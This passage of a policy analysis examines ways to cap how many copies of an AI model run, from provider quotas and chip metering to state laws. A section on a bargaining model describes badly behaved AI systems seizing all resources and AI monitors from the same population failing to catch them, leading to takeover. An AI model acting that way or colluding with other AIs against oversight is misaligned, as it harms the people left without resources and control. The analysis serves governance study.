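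Salib and Goldstein argue for AI-run companies with property to lose, which is almost the opposite of what Hoel and Aguirre want. Both sides agree that punishment has to fall on whoever makes the decision. But if an AI system can move its property to a sister company before a judgment, the threat of losing it does little to restrain the system. Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore seems to need some rule against multiplying companies as much as Hoel and Aguirre's does.

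They also set aside the most capable AI systems, which may not need anything from people. Mohseni bases his objection on this exception. Trade restrains an AI system only while it gains more from continuing to trade than from breaking the agreement, and its gains from trading with people shrink to nothing as it learns to do without them.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence even if AI systems never voted, broke a law or sought power. It starts from the premise that economies and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work.

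In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 percent of national output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. Unhappy workers can strike. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a practical reason, apart from elections, to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI does the work, all these sources of influence weaken at once. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented.

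Some evidence comes from oil states. Mohseni cites a 2001 study by Ross for the finding that states that depend little on taxing their citizens tend to be less accountable to them. This is only a tendency, since Norway found oil and remained a democracy. But Norway's government still depends on Norwegians to teach its children and staff its hospitals and army, so its experience is weak evidence about a state that could do without them.

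Pensioners are a better counterexample. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies treat them generously because they vote. This suggests that the vote can protect people who aren't economically useful. Nobody knows whether it would still do so if almost no one were economically useful and machines had also replaced the officials who count the votes and the police who enforce the result.

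Kulveit and colleagues note that copying gives firms and investors a strong reason to switch from people to AI. A strict enough copy limit would leave too few instances to do all the work, so institutions would still need people. A limit that left plenty of AI labour for tax offices and police forces would not have this effect, even if it kept the number of instances well below what the available chips could run.

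Kulveit and colleagues also explain why any such limit would be difficult to keep. Firms and states that hold back would fall behind those that don't, and companies that profit from AI would use their growing wealth to change the rules. On this reasoning, most limits on AI influence are temporary, lasting only as long as people have the power to defend them. The paper states that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. A temporary limit could still be worth having if people used the time to find such a plan.

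### Do many copies act as one party?

A million copies of an AI model with one aim would be more like a single very large organisation than like a million AI systems with different aims, which would compete with one another and which people could play off against each other.

Mohseni's model, published in November 2026, makes the difference precise. People and AI systems divide a fixed stock of resources, and people receive a share $x$. The AI systems in this part of the model don't care about people, and give them resources only in return for what they contribute. Let $\theta$ be the fraction of its output that an AI system could still produce without people. An AI system that works with people keeps a fraction $1-x$ of full output, so it is willing to work with them only if

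$$1 - x \ge \theta, \quad\text{that is,}\quad x \le 1 - \theta.$$

If AI systems can produce 40 percent of their output without people, people can get at most 60 percent of the resources. A single AI system with all the bargaining power would give them much less, either just enough to keep them working or what they would have if negotiations failed, whichever is more. If two or more AI systems compete to work with people, they outbid each other until the human share reaches 60 percent. Once AI systems can produce 90 percent of their output without people, people can get at most 10 percent, however many AI systems compete.

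Mohseni adds that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may bargain as a single party, and people would then lose the benefit of competition between AI systems. This is a comment on the result, as Mohseni's bargaining model doesn't include such copies. Competition between people works against them, because when several groups can supply the same thing, they underbid each other and each ends up with only what it would have had without a deal.

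The number of copies doesn't appear in the formula, so a copy limit would help people in this model only if it kept $\theta$ low, for instance by leaving too few instances to run the power plants and chip factories without human workers. Even then, whoever controlled the scarce resource would have the bargaining power. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small elite controls what the AI depends on. The elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent, while everyone else needs the AI to care about them long before that point. A government that gave permits for copies to a few companies could create such an elite.

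Whether copies of a model would act together probably depends on the situation. If one instance negotiates for a landlord and another for the tenant, they will usually bargain against each other because their instructions conflict. But the developer can change both instances' weights or standing instructions, and both share any hidden defect in the model. A thousand copies may therefore act independently in everyday business but as a single party when the developer's interests are at stake. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances may share rights and responsibilities, much as a person is responsible today for what he did last year.

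Unlimited copying could weaken institutions in which people check each other's work. A panel of three judges is better than one judge because three people tend to make different mistakes, but three copies of one model may make the same mistake. Mohseni shows how such checks could fail. Suppose well-behaved AI systems leave people 20 percent of the resources, while badly behaved ones keep everything and so grow faster. If monitors catch half of the bad systems and take away 80 percent of their resources, bad systems lose 40 percent on average. That is more than the 20 percent that well-behaved systems give up, so the bad systems die out. But if the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, some of them are bad too and catch nobody. Once more than half of the population is bad, the average loss falls below 20 percent and the bad systems take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing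 monitors from outside the population they monitor.

### Have fake crowds worked so far?

The threat reports that OpenAI has published since May 2024 contain little evidence that AI-run influence campaigns are having large effects. Most of the campaigns they describe used OpenAI's models to produce text but drew little engagement. This suggests that cheap copies alone are not enough to sway the public.

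That makes sense, because producing more text doesn't give readers more attention. But OpenAI can report only on campaigns it detects, and it may miss the most skilful ones. Attention on social media is also a poor guide to what happens in a public consultation, where officials may be obliged to consider every submission. An operator who wants to distort a count of opinions needs thousands of identities rather than an attentive audience, and AI can write a plausible letter for each one.

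### Could proof of personhood replace a limit?

Proof of personhood is a way to show that an account belongs to a real human who has no other account in the same system, ideally without revealing who the person is. A public consultation that required it would accept one submission per person. People could still use an AI model to write their submissions, but running a million copies of the model would not let anyone submit more than once.

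For petitions and consultations, this is clearly better than a copy limit because it limits the thing officials want to count, as election rules already do.

The main way around a credential requirement is to rent other people's credentials. If people would lend theirs for $10, submitting 11,000 comments would cost $110,000 instead of $12, and would involve 11,000 people who might talk about it. That would deter a prankster but perhaps not an industry with billions at stake. The paid stand-in at the head of an M-corp presents the same problem. Requiring credentials would also burden honest people. Somebody has to issue the credentials, and people without papers, or with good reason to fear their government, could lose access to public debate.

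For companies, the equivalent is to trace control back to a person. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes an identity system that follows the chain of control behind each company or machine, whether it runs through shell companies or autonomous software. If the chain doesn't end in a human or an accountable fiduciary (someone with a legal duty to act for others), the system treats the company or machine as dormant. An operator could found a thousand sister companies, but all would lead back to the same person or be treated as dormant. This would work only where banks, registries and courts required it.

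Proof of personhood wouldn't affect influence that doesn't depend on being counted, such as personal persuasion. A campaign could openly use chatbots to talk to real voters. Writing 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, to each of 155 million American voters would cost about $620,000 at $4 per million tokens, which is a small sum in a presidential race. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured, a single rack of 72 chips could produce all that text in a little over three weeks. A copy limit could prevent this only by allowing each campaign less than one rack's worth of instances and stopping its supporters from lending it theirs.

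## How could chips and servers enforce a limit?

A copy limit works only if somebody can refuse to start another instance. Companies that sell access to AI models do this every day because they have too few chips to meet demand, but their quotas depend on the companies' cooperation. Several proposed devices would let a chip itself enforce a limit or help outsiders check one, though most exist only as designs or laboratory tests.

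### Quotas that providers already apply

DeepSeek's quota is very close to a true copy limit. According to DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation*, each account may have 500 requests to the V4 Pro model open at once, or 2,500 to the Flash model. A request counts from when the customer sends it until the model finishes its reply. Once an account reaches its limit, the server refuses further requests with an error code, and the customer's software has to try again later. A request within the limit may still have to wait for free chips, but the server closes the connection if the model hasn't started within ten minutes.

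Creating more access keys doesn't raise a DeepSeek customer's limit, because all keys on an account share it. DeepInfra's *Rate Limits* describes a looser rule of 200 simultaneous requests per model, so a customer who uses two models can have 400. DeepInfra considers 200 enough even for most services with hundreds of thousands of daily users. That is plausible, since 200 instances running all day provide about 17 million seconds of model time, or nearly a minute for each of 300,000 people.

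Anthropic limits tokens and requests per minute instead. The server keeps an allowance for each customer organisation, refills it continuously and subtracts what each request uses. It estimates the input when a request arrives and counts the output as the model generates it. When the allowance runs out, the server rejects requests and usually gives a wait time in seconds. The highest standard tier in Anthropic's *Rate limits* allows 800,000 output tokens per minute from Claude Fable 5.2, enough for about 380 instances each generating 35 tokens per second. The lowest tier allows 100,000, enough for about 48 instances at that speed.

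Anthropic also limits how fast a customer's usage can grow. Each minute, an organisation's usage can rise only a fixed amount above its recent peak, even if it is far below the overall quota. A growth limit like this could be as useful for limiting copies as the quota itself, because it would slow an agent that suddenly started thousands of sub-agents.

Under Oracle's *Service Limits for Generative AI*, customers who want their own group of chips for running a model start with a quota of zero clusters and have to ask Oracle for more.

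*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways of governing AI models in use and counts quotas among the fifteen whose basic technology is already in commercial production. A regulator could order providers to tighten their quotas without anyone building new equipment. But these quotas apply to each customer separately, so they don't limit the total. A provider with 10,000 customers, each at DeepSeek's limit of 500, would be running 5 million instances with nobody over quota. To limit copies, the regulator would have to set a total for the provider, including its own staff's use, and let the provider divide it up.

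A customer can also spread work over several accounts or companies. Providers could share customer records to catch this, though this would reduce privacy somewhat. A provider that wants to cheat is a more serious problem, because it controls both the servers and the logs. Ansari finds none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a state that runs the models itself. A regulator who doesn't trust the operator needs evidence from the hardware.

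### Checking where the chips are

A location check helps a regulator keep track of the chips, and so of the total FLOP/s available to run copies, but it doesn't limit copies directly.

Each advanced AI chip holds its own secret key. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with the key and sends back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in ten milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower, which reduces the maximum to about 1,000 kilometres. Measurements from several servers narrow down the chip's location further.

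The chipmaker has to write the firmware, somebody has to run the servers, and the owner has to keep the chips connected. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 to $12.5 million per year. These costs are very small compared with chipmakers' profits. Researchers have built a simple prototype on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has developed its own version, reportedly for Blackwell chips first. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes Nvidia's version as optional software that customers install themselves, which would not be enough for a regulator who suspects the customer.

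The US Congress may soon require some kind of check on exported chips. In early December 2026, the House put the Chip Security Act into its final version of the annual defence bill, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The semiconductor industry's association had called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

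The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling, and it may not lead to electronic checks at all. The March version also accepts periodic on-site audits and leaves the choice to the Commerce Department, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman objects that owners could move chips before an audit they know is coming.

Even a surprise visit can fail. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment alleging that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers they had already shipped to China. Electronic checks would make this deception harder, because a replica can't produce the real chip's signature. But an owner may be able to distort the delays, and a chip in a warehouse doesn't respond. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest combining electronic checks with other methods, such as having an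 inspector pick a chip at random and require the owner to send it to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours.

Most location checks also leave enforcement to somebody else. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes an additional chip that would use 5G signals to locate a device and could itself act against one in the wrong place. But a chip in the right place can still run as many copies as its speed allows.

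### Proving what a chip has run

Cryptographic attestation lets an outsider check which software a machine is running. When the machine starts, it computes a short fingerprint of its firmware and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The outsider compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version. Some processors also have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, where not even the machine's owner can read or change a program while it runs. If the operator loads the model there, the machine can also sign fingerprints of the weights and the software that serves them.

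Proof that a chip loaded a certain model doesn't show whether it served one instance or a thousand. But the approved software could include a counter like DeepSeek's and, if the limit were 500 requests at once, refuse the 501st. Attestation would then give a regulator good reason to trust the provider's count. The limit would apply to whatever unit the approved software counts, and both the chipmaker and the operator would have to cooperate.

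Nvidia's current attestation service covers a chip's firmware state and whether its security mode is on, but not its location. Ansari expects attested inference to take another two to three years, mainly because providers haven't built it into their products. Google, for instance, sells sealed virtual machines but doesn't offer its Gemini models inside them. A mathematical proof that a given model produced a given answer would remove the need to trust the hardware, but such proofs still require far too much computation for the largest models.

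A regulator could also rerun a sample of the work on other chips. The results may not match exactly, because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the type of chip and often on how many requests it processes together (the batch size). *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that the output of Nvidia systems can still be reproduced to the last bit if the software avoids one class of operations and the operator records details such as the chip type, the exact weights and the batch size.

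This dependence on batch size could help enforce a copy limit. If an operator claims to have processed 100 requests together but processed 800, the rerun may produce different last digits. The batch size is nearly a count of the instances sharing one set of weights, so the regulator would be checking the number of copies as well as the identity of the model. But DeepSeek's V4 uses software whose results don't depend on the batch size, so a regulator might have to require software whose results do.

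If one percent of an operator's records are false, 300 random reruns have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false record. But reruns can't reveal an instance that the operator never recorded, so the regulator also has to know whether the chips had spare capacity for hidden work.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how heavily an operator is using each chip. The verifier sends the chip a large multiplication problem made from fresh random numbers, so the operator can't prepare the answer in advance. A chip with free capacity solves it in a predictable time, and a chip that is busy with other work should take longer. The verifier can check the answer without repeating the whole calculation. Because the method estimates chip use, it can support a compute cap but not a count of instances.

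Reruns create a privacy problem, because a verifier can't repeat a conversation without the customer's prompt. Many people would reasonably object to sharing a chat about an illness or a lawsuit. The verifier could do the rerun inside a sealed environment and release only whether the result matched, but then the customer has to trust that the environment doesn't leak the prompt.

### A licence that runs out

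With metered inference, the chip itself stops when its permission runs out. A "governor", meaning whoever has authority over the chips, licenses a certain amount of running time, FLOP or possibly tokens, and the operator needs new permission once that is used up. Aguirre, who also co-wrote the paper on M-corps, lists this among possible hardware controls in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*.

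Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a simple version in detail:

1. The regulator writes a small file with the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance, and signs it with a secret key.
2. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the identity number is its own, and rejects any licence number that isn't higher than the last one it used.
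3. It records the licence as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows $10^{15}$ clock cycles, the basic ticks that pace a chip's work. At about 1.8 billion cycles per second, the licence lasts a little over six days. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them, and because the aim was to switch whole chips on or off. A licence meant to limit copies would work better if it counted floating-point operations (FLOP) instead.

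A licence in FLOP needs an estimate of what one copy uses. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 was 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. The table assumes that each instance writes 35 tokens per second and that chips reach 12 percent of their rated speed, about what Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI implies:

| | 100 billion FLOP per token | 600 billion FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| One instance for one hour | $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP | $7.6 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP |
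| A million instance-hours | $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP |
| H100 chip-hours needed | about 15,000 | about 88,000 |
| Licences of $10^{15}$ clock cycles | about 95 | about 570 |

If the regulator issued $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP based on the first column, but the second was correct, the operator could run only about 170,000 instance-hours. If the regulator made the opposite mistake, the operator could run six times as many copies as intended. Clock-cycle licences are looser still, because an operator who raised the chips' efficiency from 12 to 30 percent could run two and a half times as many copies with the same licences.

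A licence for a million instance-hours would let an operator run a million copies for an hour or about 1,400 for a month. To limit the number running at once, the regulator would have to issue small licences that expire quickly, or cap the combined FLOP/s of the licensed chips. Otherwise an operator could save up licences and use them all at the same time. To prevent this, Petrie proposes making the operator prove that a chip has used its old licences before it gets new ones.

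Existing chips can't easily support short licences. The most secure place to record a used licence is a set of tiny fuses that the chip can burn but not restore, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burns one fuse, a hundred fuses would last about 21 months with licences of Petrie's size, but only about four days with one-hour licences. The chip could instead send the regulator a new random request for each licence, which the regulator would sign. This needs no fuses, but a failure of the regulator's servers could then stop every chip.

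A lapse could seriously harm a hospital or a power company that relies on AI. Under one proposal, a chip would therefore slow to 1 percent of its normal speed instead of stopping. An operator with a million instances could still run around 10,000 for essential services.

### How close are metered chips?

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a working demonstration would take three months and a more robust version six months, and that chipmakers could install it on existing chips with a software update. The H100 already won't start with unapproved firmware, and it can block owners from reinstalling older versions to avoid the meter. Petrie thought the update would probably be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 update to restrict cryptocurrency mining, because it wouldn't need to recognise what the chip is working on.

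Chipmakers have not adopted on-chip metering. In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed it as needing research and cited an assessment that found no working prototypes. The H100 chip has counters for FLOP, memory use and power, but engineers built them to find faults, and the counters are not secure against an owner falsifying the readings.

Two sturdier designs would need new hardware. One would scatter about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each able to disable part of it. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would equal about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. The other would put a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip, in a sealed case that destroys the processor's secrets if someone opens it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that such a device would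 take one to two years to develop, and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips.

Building meters into new chips takes longer. Ansari cites a 2024 estimate that developing these chips would take 18 months to four years, and that they would take four more years to become widespread. That last figure now looks pessimistic. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold per year and every new chip has a meter, metered chips would provide about 70 percent of capacity after one year and 90 percent after two, though the unmetered chips could still run a great many copies.

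No meter is likely to withstand every attack by a determined owner. Petrie accepts that the firmware version would be open to physical tampering, but expects this to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. That is fairly good protection for a copy limit, because one H100 runs only about 11 to 68 instances on the table's figures, so breaking a few chips by hand would hardly matter. A firmware flaw or a stolen signing key would be much worse because it could remove the limit from all the chips at once.

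### Telling AI inference from other computing

A meter that counts clock cycles or FLOP doesn't distinguish running an AI model from other computing. A laboratory that used its AI chips to simulate proteins would use up its allowance without running any copies of a model. The simplest solution is to accept this and cap all computing on AI chips. To exempt other kinds of work, a regulator would need to know what each chip is doing.

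Software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centres, using measurements such as power use and network traffic. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested such methods on operators who try to disguise their work.

More recent research monitors chips from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a sensor around the cable that powers a chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A monitor trained on the current from idle periods and inference flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the intervals when the chip was training a model, even when Kimpson used one of five methods to hide the training. When training alternated with inference, the monitor caught all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

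Once the sensor is in place, it doesn't need the operator's cooperation. But Kimpson's method needs honest recordings of permitted work to start from, and incomplete or corrupt ones can undermine it. The monitor also raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm isn't enough to estimate a rate, but if 100,000 chips each produced one that often, inspectors would receive about 11,000 per hour.

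Kimpson's test was designed for rules that permit inference and prohibit training. A copy limit restricts inference itself, so the regulator would have to catch an operator who disguises inference as something else, or who runs 800 instances and declares 100. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) covers more of the problem of disguised inference than Kimpson's test does. It uses power recordings from an Nvidia H200 running seventeen open models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work. Of these recordings, 930 are genuine, and in the other 680 the researchers tried to mislead an observer.

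Power readings are less intrusive than logs of prompts because they contain no text from users' conversations. They can still reveal when a company is training a new model or how busy its service is, and a competitor would pay for that information. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that governments could also use such systems for surveillance. Aguirre would address these concerns by collecting only usage data and letting outsiders inspect the software that collects it. He also argues that the rules would bind only a few large companies. That would protect people who own an ordinary computer, but many of them use AI through those companies.

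### Limits on connections and speed

An allow-list restricts which chips can work together. Before two chips open a fast connection, each checks the other's signed identity against a list the governor has approved. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting these connections so that a chip outside the group can't join. The limit applies to the size of a cluster. The chipmaker, the maker of the network equipment and the operator would all have to cooperate. One proposal from an American government request for comments would keep connections outside an approved group below one gigabyte per second.

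This could make it harder to train a very large model, although developers are learning to train over slow connections. It would do very little to limit copies, because each instance can run without exchanging anything with the others. An operator could fill a building with separate groups of chips. A hundred of Epoch AI's 72-chip racks, with no connection between them, could serve about 1.1 million instances of Kimi K2.6.

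Slow connections between racks would not stop the instances from working as a team. One rack writes only about two megabytes of text per second, and a link of one gigabyte per second could carry about 500 times as much. The same link could move the stored intermediate results of an 8,000-token conversation to another rack in about 0.3 seconds.

Allow-lists might be more useful for enforcing a speed limit, which caps how fast a model runs. Fast output for a single instance often requires spreading the model over many closely connected chips, so limiting chips to smaller groups would tend to slow it down. Keep the Future Human mentions this method and "more sophisticated means", but doesn't give a design for them.

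Providers could impose a speed limit in software today, since they already sell fast and standard service separately. A speed limit alone would not cap the number of copies, but it would stop firms from getting around an instance limit by buying faster output. If each instance were limited to 35 tokens per second, a hundred permitted instances could produce at most 3,500 tokens per second.

### Who holds the keys?

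Whoever signs the licences decides who can use AI. A government could refuse to renew the licences of a newspaper that criticised it, or give its friends a larger allowance. It wouldn't have to seize any equipment, because the chips would stop working when their licences expired. Aguirre concedes that within one country this "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation", but prefers it to a government taking over the most powerful AI systems.

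In Aguirre's proposal, the governor is by default the company that sells the chips. Petrie thinks chipmakers shouldn't decide on licences because they have conflicts of interest, and leaves the choice of regulator open. But even if a regulator signs all the licences, the chipmaker still signs the firmware that checks them. A chipmaker under pressure from its own government could release firmware that doesn't enforce the regulator's decisions.

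Foreign buyers have reason to distrust such a system. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a report that China's cyber regulator met with Nvidia over claims that its chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Whether or not the claims were true, China treated the possibility as a serious security issue. A country that relied on foreign chips for its hospitals and army would take a considerable risk if another country could let the chips' licences lapse.

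Both Aguirre and Petrie suggest sharing the power by requiring several signatures on each licence. Suppose nine governments hold keys and any six can issue a licence. Five governments can't authorise extra copies for themselves, but any four can stop every chip by refusing to sign. If only three signatures are needed, it takes seven refusals to stop the chips, but any three governments can license as many copies as they like. In general, if $N$ of $M$ key holders must sign, any $N$ can permit more copies and any $M - N + 1$ can block all copies. Raising $N$ therefore makes the limit harder to evade, but lets a smaller group stop every chip.

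A different arrangement would let chips run unless several countries agreed to disable them. No single country could then cause a shutdown by doing nothing, but a violator with enough allies could keep its chips running. Ansari reports that researchers have proposed this kind of shared control, but that nobody has designed it in detail.

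## Which laws could limit the number of copies, and do any exist?

No law in force appears to cap how many instances of an AI model a company may run. The American laws that come closest regulate how developers manage the risks of their most capable models, but they don't limit how many instances a compliant developer may run.

California's SB 53 was the first of these laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it requires developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, creates a way to report critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers. New York amended its RAISE Act in early 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using the same core template.

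Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent third-party audit, starting in 2028, for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a developer promised in its published framework to cap the number of copies it runs, an auditor could presumably check that promise, but the template doesn't require such a promise. SB 315 also reserves AI regulation to the state, so a city like Chicago probably couldn't adopt its own copy limit.

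The European Union's AI Act requires providers to register certain high-risk systems in a public database before selling them or putting them into service. One entry covers a system no matter how many copies of it run, and *Law at the Speed of AI* estimates that most AI agents fall outside the high-risk category.

Federal law in the United States offers even less. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from August, includes only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, sets up voluntary testing of the most capable models. That part of the order doesn't authorise compulsory licences for developing or releasing models, so an agency couldn't base a copy limit on it, though Congress could still enact one.

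GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* reviews six bills from the year to March 2026 that explicitly address AI and work. Their two priorities are training workers and collecting better data on what is happening to jobs. GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI, and questions whether training programmes could grow fast enough if the effects came quickly.

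State legislatures are moving away from broad AI rules. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states this session, with a shift towards specific products and uses. Colorado repealed its broad AI Act in May and replaced it before the delayed original took effect. A limit on all copies of all models would go against that trend.

### A ceiling on computing speed

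Aguirre's essay for Keep the Future Human proposes the most specific numerical limit. He wants every jurisdiction that hosts AI systems to limit the rate of computation behind a model's output to $10^{20}$ FLOP/s, mainly to prevent superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) rather than to protect jobs. A separate limit of $10^{27}$ FLOP on the total computation that goes into an output, including training, would restrict a model's size but have little effect on how many copies of it run.

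To convert the speed limit into instances, suppose that a model needs 300 billion FLOP per token, about the middle of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, and that each instance writes 35 tokens per second:

$$3\times10^{11}\times 35 \approx 1.05\times10^{13}\ \text{FLOP/s per instance}$$

Dividing $10^{20}$ by this gives about 9.5 million instances. But chips running models reach only 5 to 30 percent of their rated speed. If the limit applies to the rated speed of the chips, which is much easier to check, it allows about 0.5 to 3 million instances:

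| Share of rated speed that the chips reach | Instances under a limit of $10^{20}$ FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 480,000 |
| 12% | about 1.1 million |
| 30% | about 2.9 million |
| 100% (limit on operations performed) | about 9.5 million |

As a rough check, the limit would allow 139 racks like Epoch AI's 72-chip rack running Kimi K2.6. With short prompts, each would run about 11,000 instances, for a total of about 1.5 million. But this count uses the chips' rated speed for four-bit numbers. The same chips perform fewer eight-bit operations per second, so a limit on those would allow more racks. A law would have to specify which operations it counts. Aguirre would leave such details to a standards body, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States.

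If matching one person's workday takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, 0.5 to 3 million instances running all day would do the work of 200,000 to 11 million people. Even the top of that range is small compared with the world's workforce. However, the limit applies to each connected system, and there could be many.

A limit of $10^{20}$ FLOP/s per system corresponds to roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI used about 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If separate groups of chips serving separate customers count as separate systems, OpenAI could comply by dividing its chips into 35 groups and keep them all running. The 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide at the time could have formed about 320 systems at the limit and run the same 150 to 900 million instances as without the law.

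If a regulator instead treated everything one company runs as a single system, OpenAI could use only about 3 percent of its chips. The legal definition of "connected" therefore matters far more than the choice between, say, $10^{20}$ and $2\times10^{20}$. Aguirre describes a system as connected neural networks and other software, which suits his concern about one very powerful system. His description leaves open whether two instances that share weights but never exchange a message are connected.

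The limit would affect Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" more directly, since those copies might all work together. But his country would already consist of millions of instances, so Aguirre's ceiling would stop it from growing much larger but wouldn't prevent anyone from building it.

The reporting duty in the same proposal may be more useful at first for limiting copies. Operators would report the computation behind every model above $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, which is about 500 H100s or two of Epoch AI's racks. They would start with good-faith quarterly estimates and gradually move to cryptographically signed figures. A regulator could then see how many chips each company devotes to running models, which outsiders now have to infer from press reports and chip sales.

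All of this is still a proposal. Aguirre thinks at least the United States and China would first have to decide independently not to build superintelligence, and then agree on how to check each other's compliance. The chips could help enforce the ceiling, for example with licences that expire.

### A freeze on data centres

A law can also limit the number of copies by limiting the data centers that house the chips. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which the U.S. Senate referred to its Commerce Committee. He promoted the bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, as Daly reports in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*.

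The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including projects already under way, but existing sites could keep running. The bill covers any site with a power capacity above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. It also covers sites of any size that develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define.

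The undefined phrase could matter a lot, because a site below 20 megawatts can still run a great many copies, even though the largest data centres now operating can draw a hundred times that, as much as 2 gigawatts. Based on benchmark figures for Kimi K2.6, an AI doing one person's work uses at most about 6 kilowatt-hours per workday, excluding cooling. Running around the clock, a 20-megawatt site uses 480,000 kilowatt-hours per day, enough for AIs doing the work of 80,000 people even at that rate.

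The moratorium would hold computing capacity near its level on the day the bill became law, without setting a target. About 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, so a freeze at the end of 2025 would have left the country with some 11.5 million H100-equivalents. If operators used all of that capacity to run models, at the same 300 billion FLOP per token, it could support roughly 110 million to 650 million instances.

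A freeze would therefore not reduce the present number of copies, but it could greatly limit growth. If capacity would have kept growing 3.3-fold per year, a complete two-year freeze would leave the United States with about an eleventh of the capacity it would otherwise have had.

How complete the freeze would be depends on what counts as an upgrade. If a company replaces old chips with newer ones that use the same power, it can run more copies in the same building. The bill prohibits "upgrading" without defining it, and a court might reasonably treat routine replacement of broken equipment as maintenance. Better software would also let the company run more copies without any change to the building.

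To stop companies from building elsewhere, the bill would ban exports of chips, computers and network equipment for AI data centres in countries without comparable laws. The ban would also cover sales within a foreign country and re-exports. This could extend the freeze well beyond the United States, but it would also involve every government that depends on American chips.

The moratorium has no end date and would last until Congress passed laws under which the federal government approves AI products before release, prevents job displacement and shares the wealth that AI companies generate. The laws would also have to ensure that future data centres have the consent of nearby communities, don't raise consumers' electricity bills and receive no subsidies. One of the laws would have to end the moratorium explicitly. The bill is therefore partly a way to press Congress and the industry to agree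 on other rules. None of the conditions for ending the moratorium concerns the number of copies, so once Congress had met them, companies could build any number of data centres that satisfied the new rules.

In the meantime, the Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, and could issue subpoenas and inspect sites. The reports would cover electricity, water, noise, wages and much else, but not the number of chips or the tokens they produce. Electricity use would still allow a rough estimate of how many copies a site could run.

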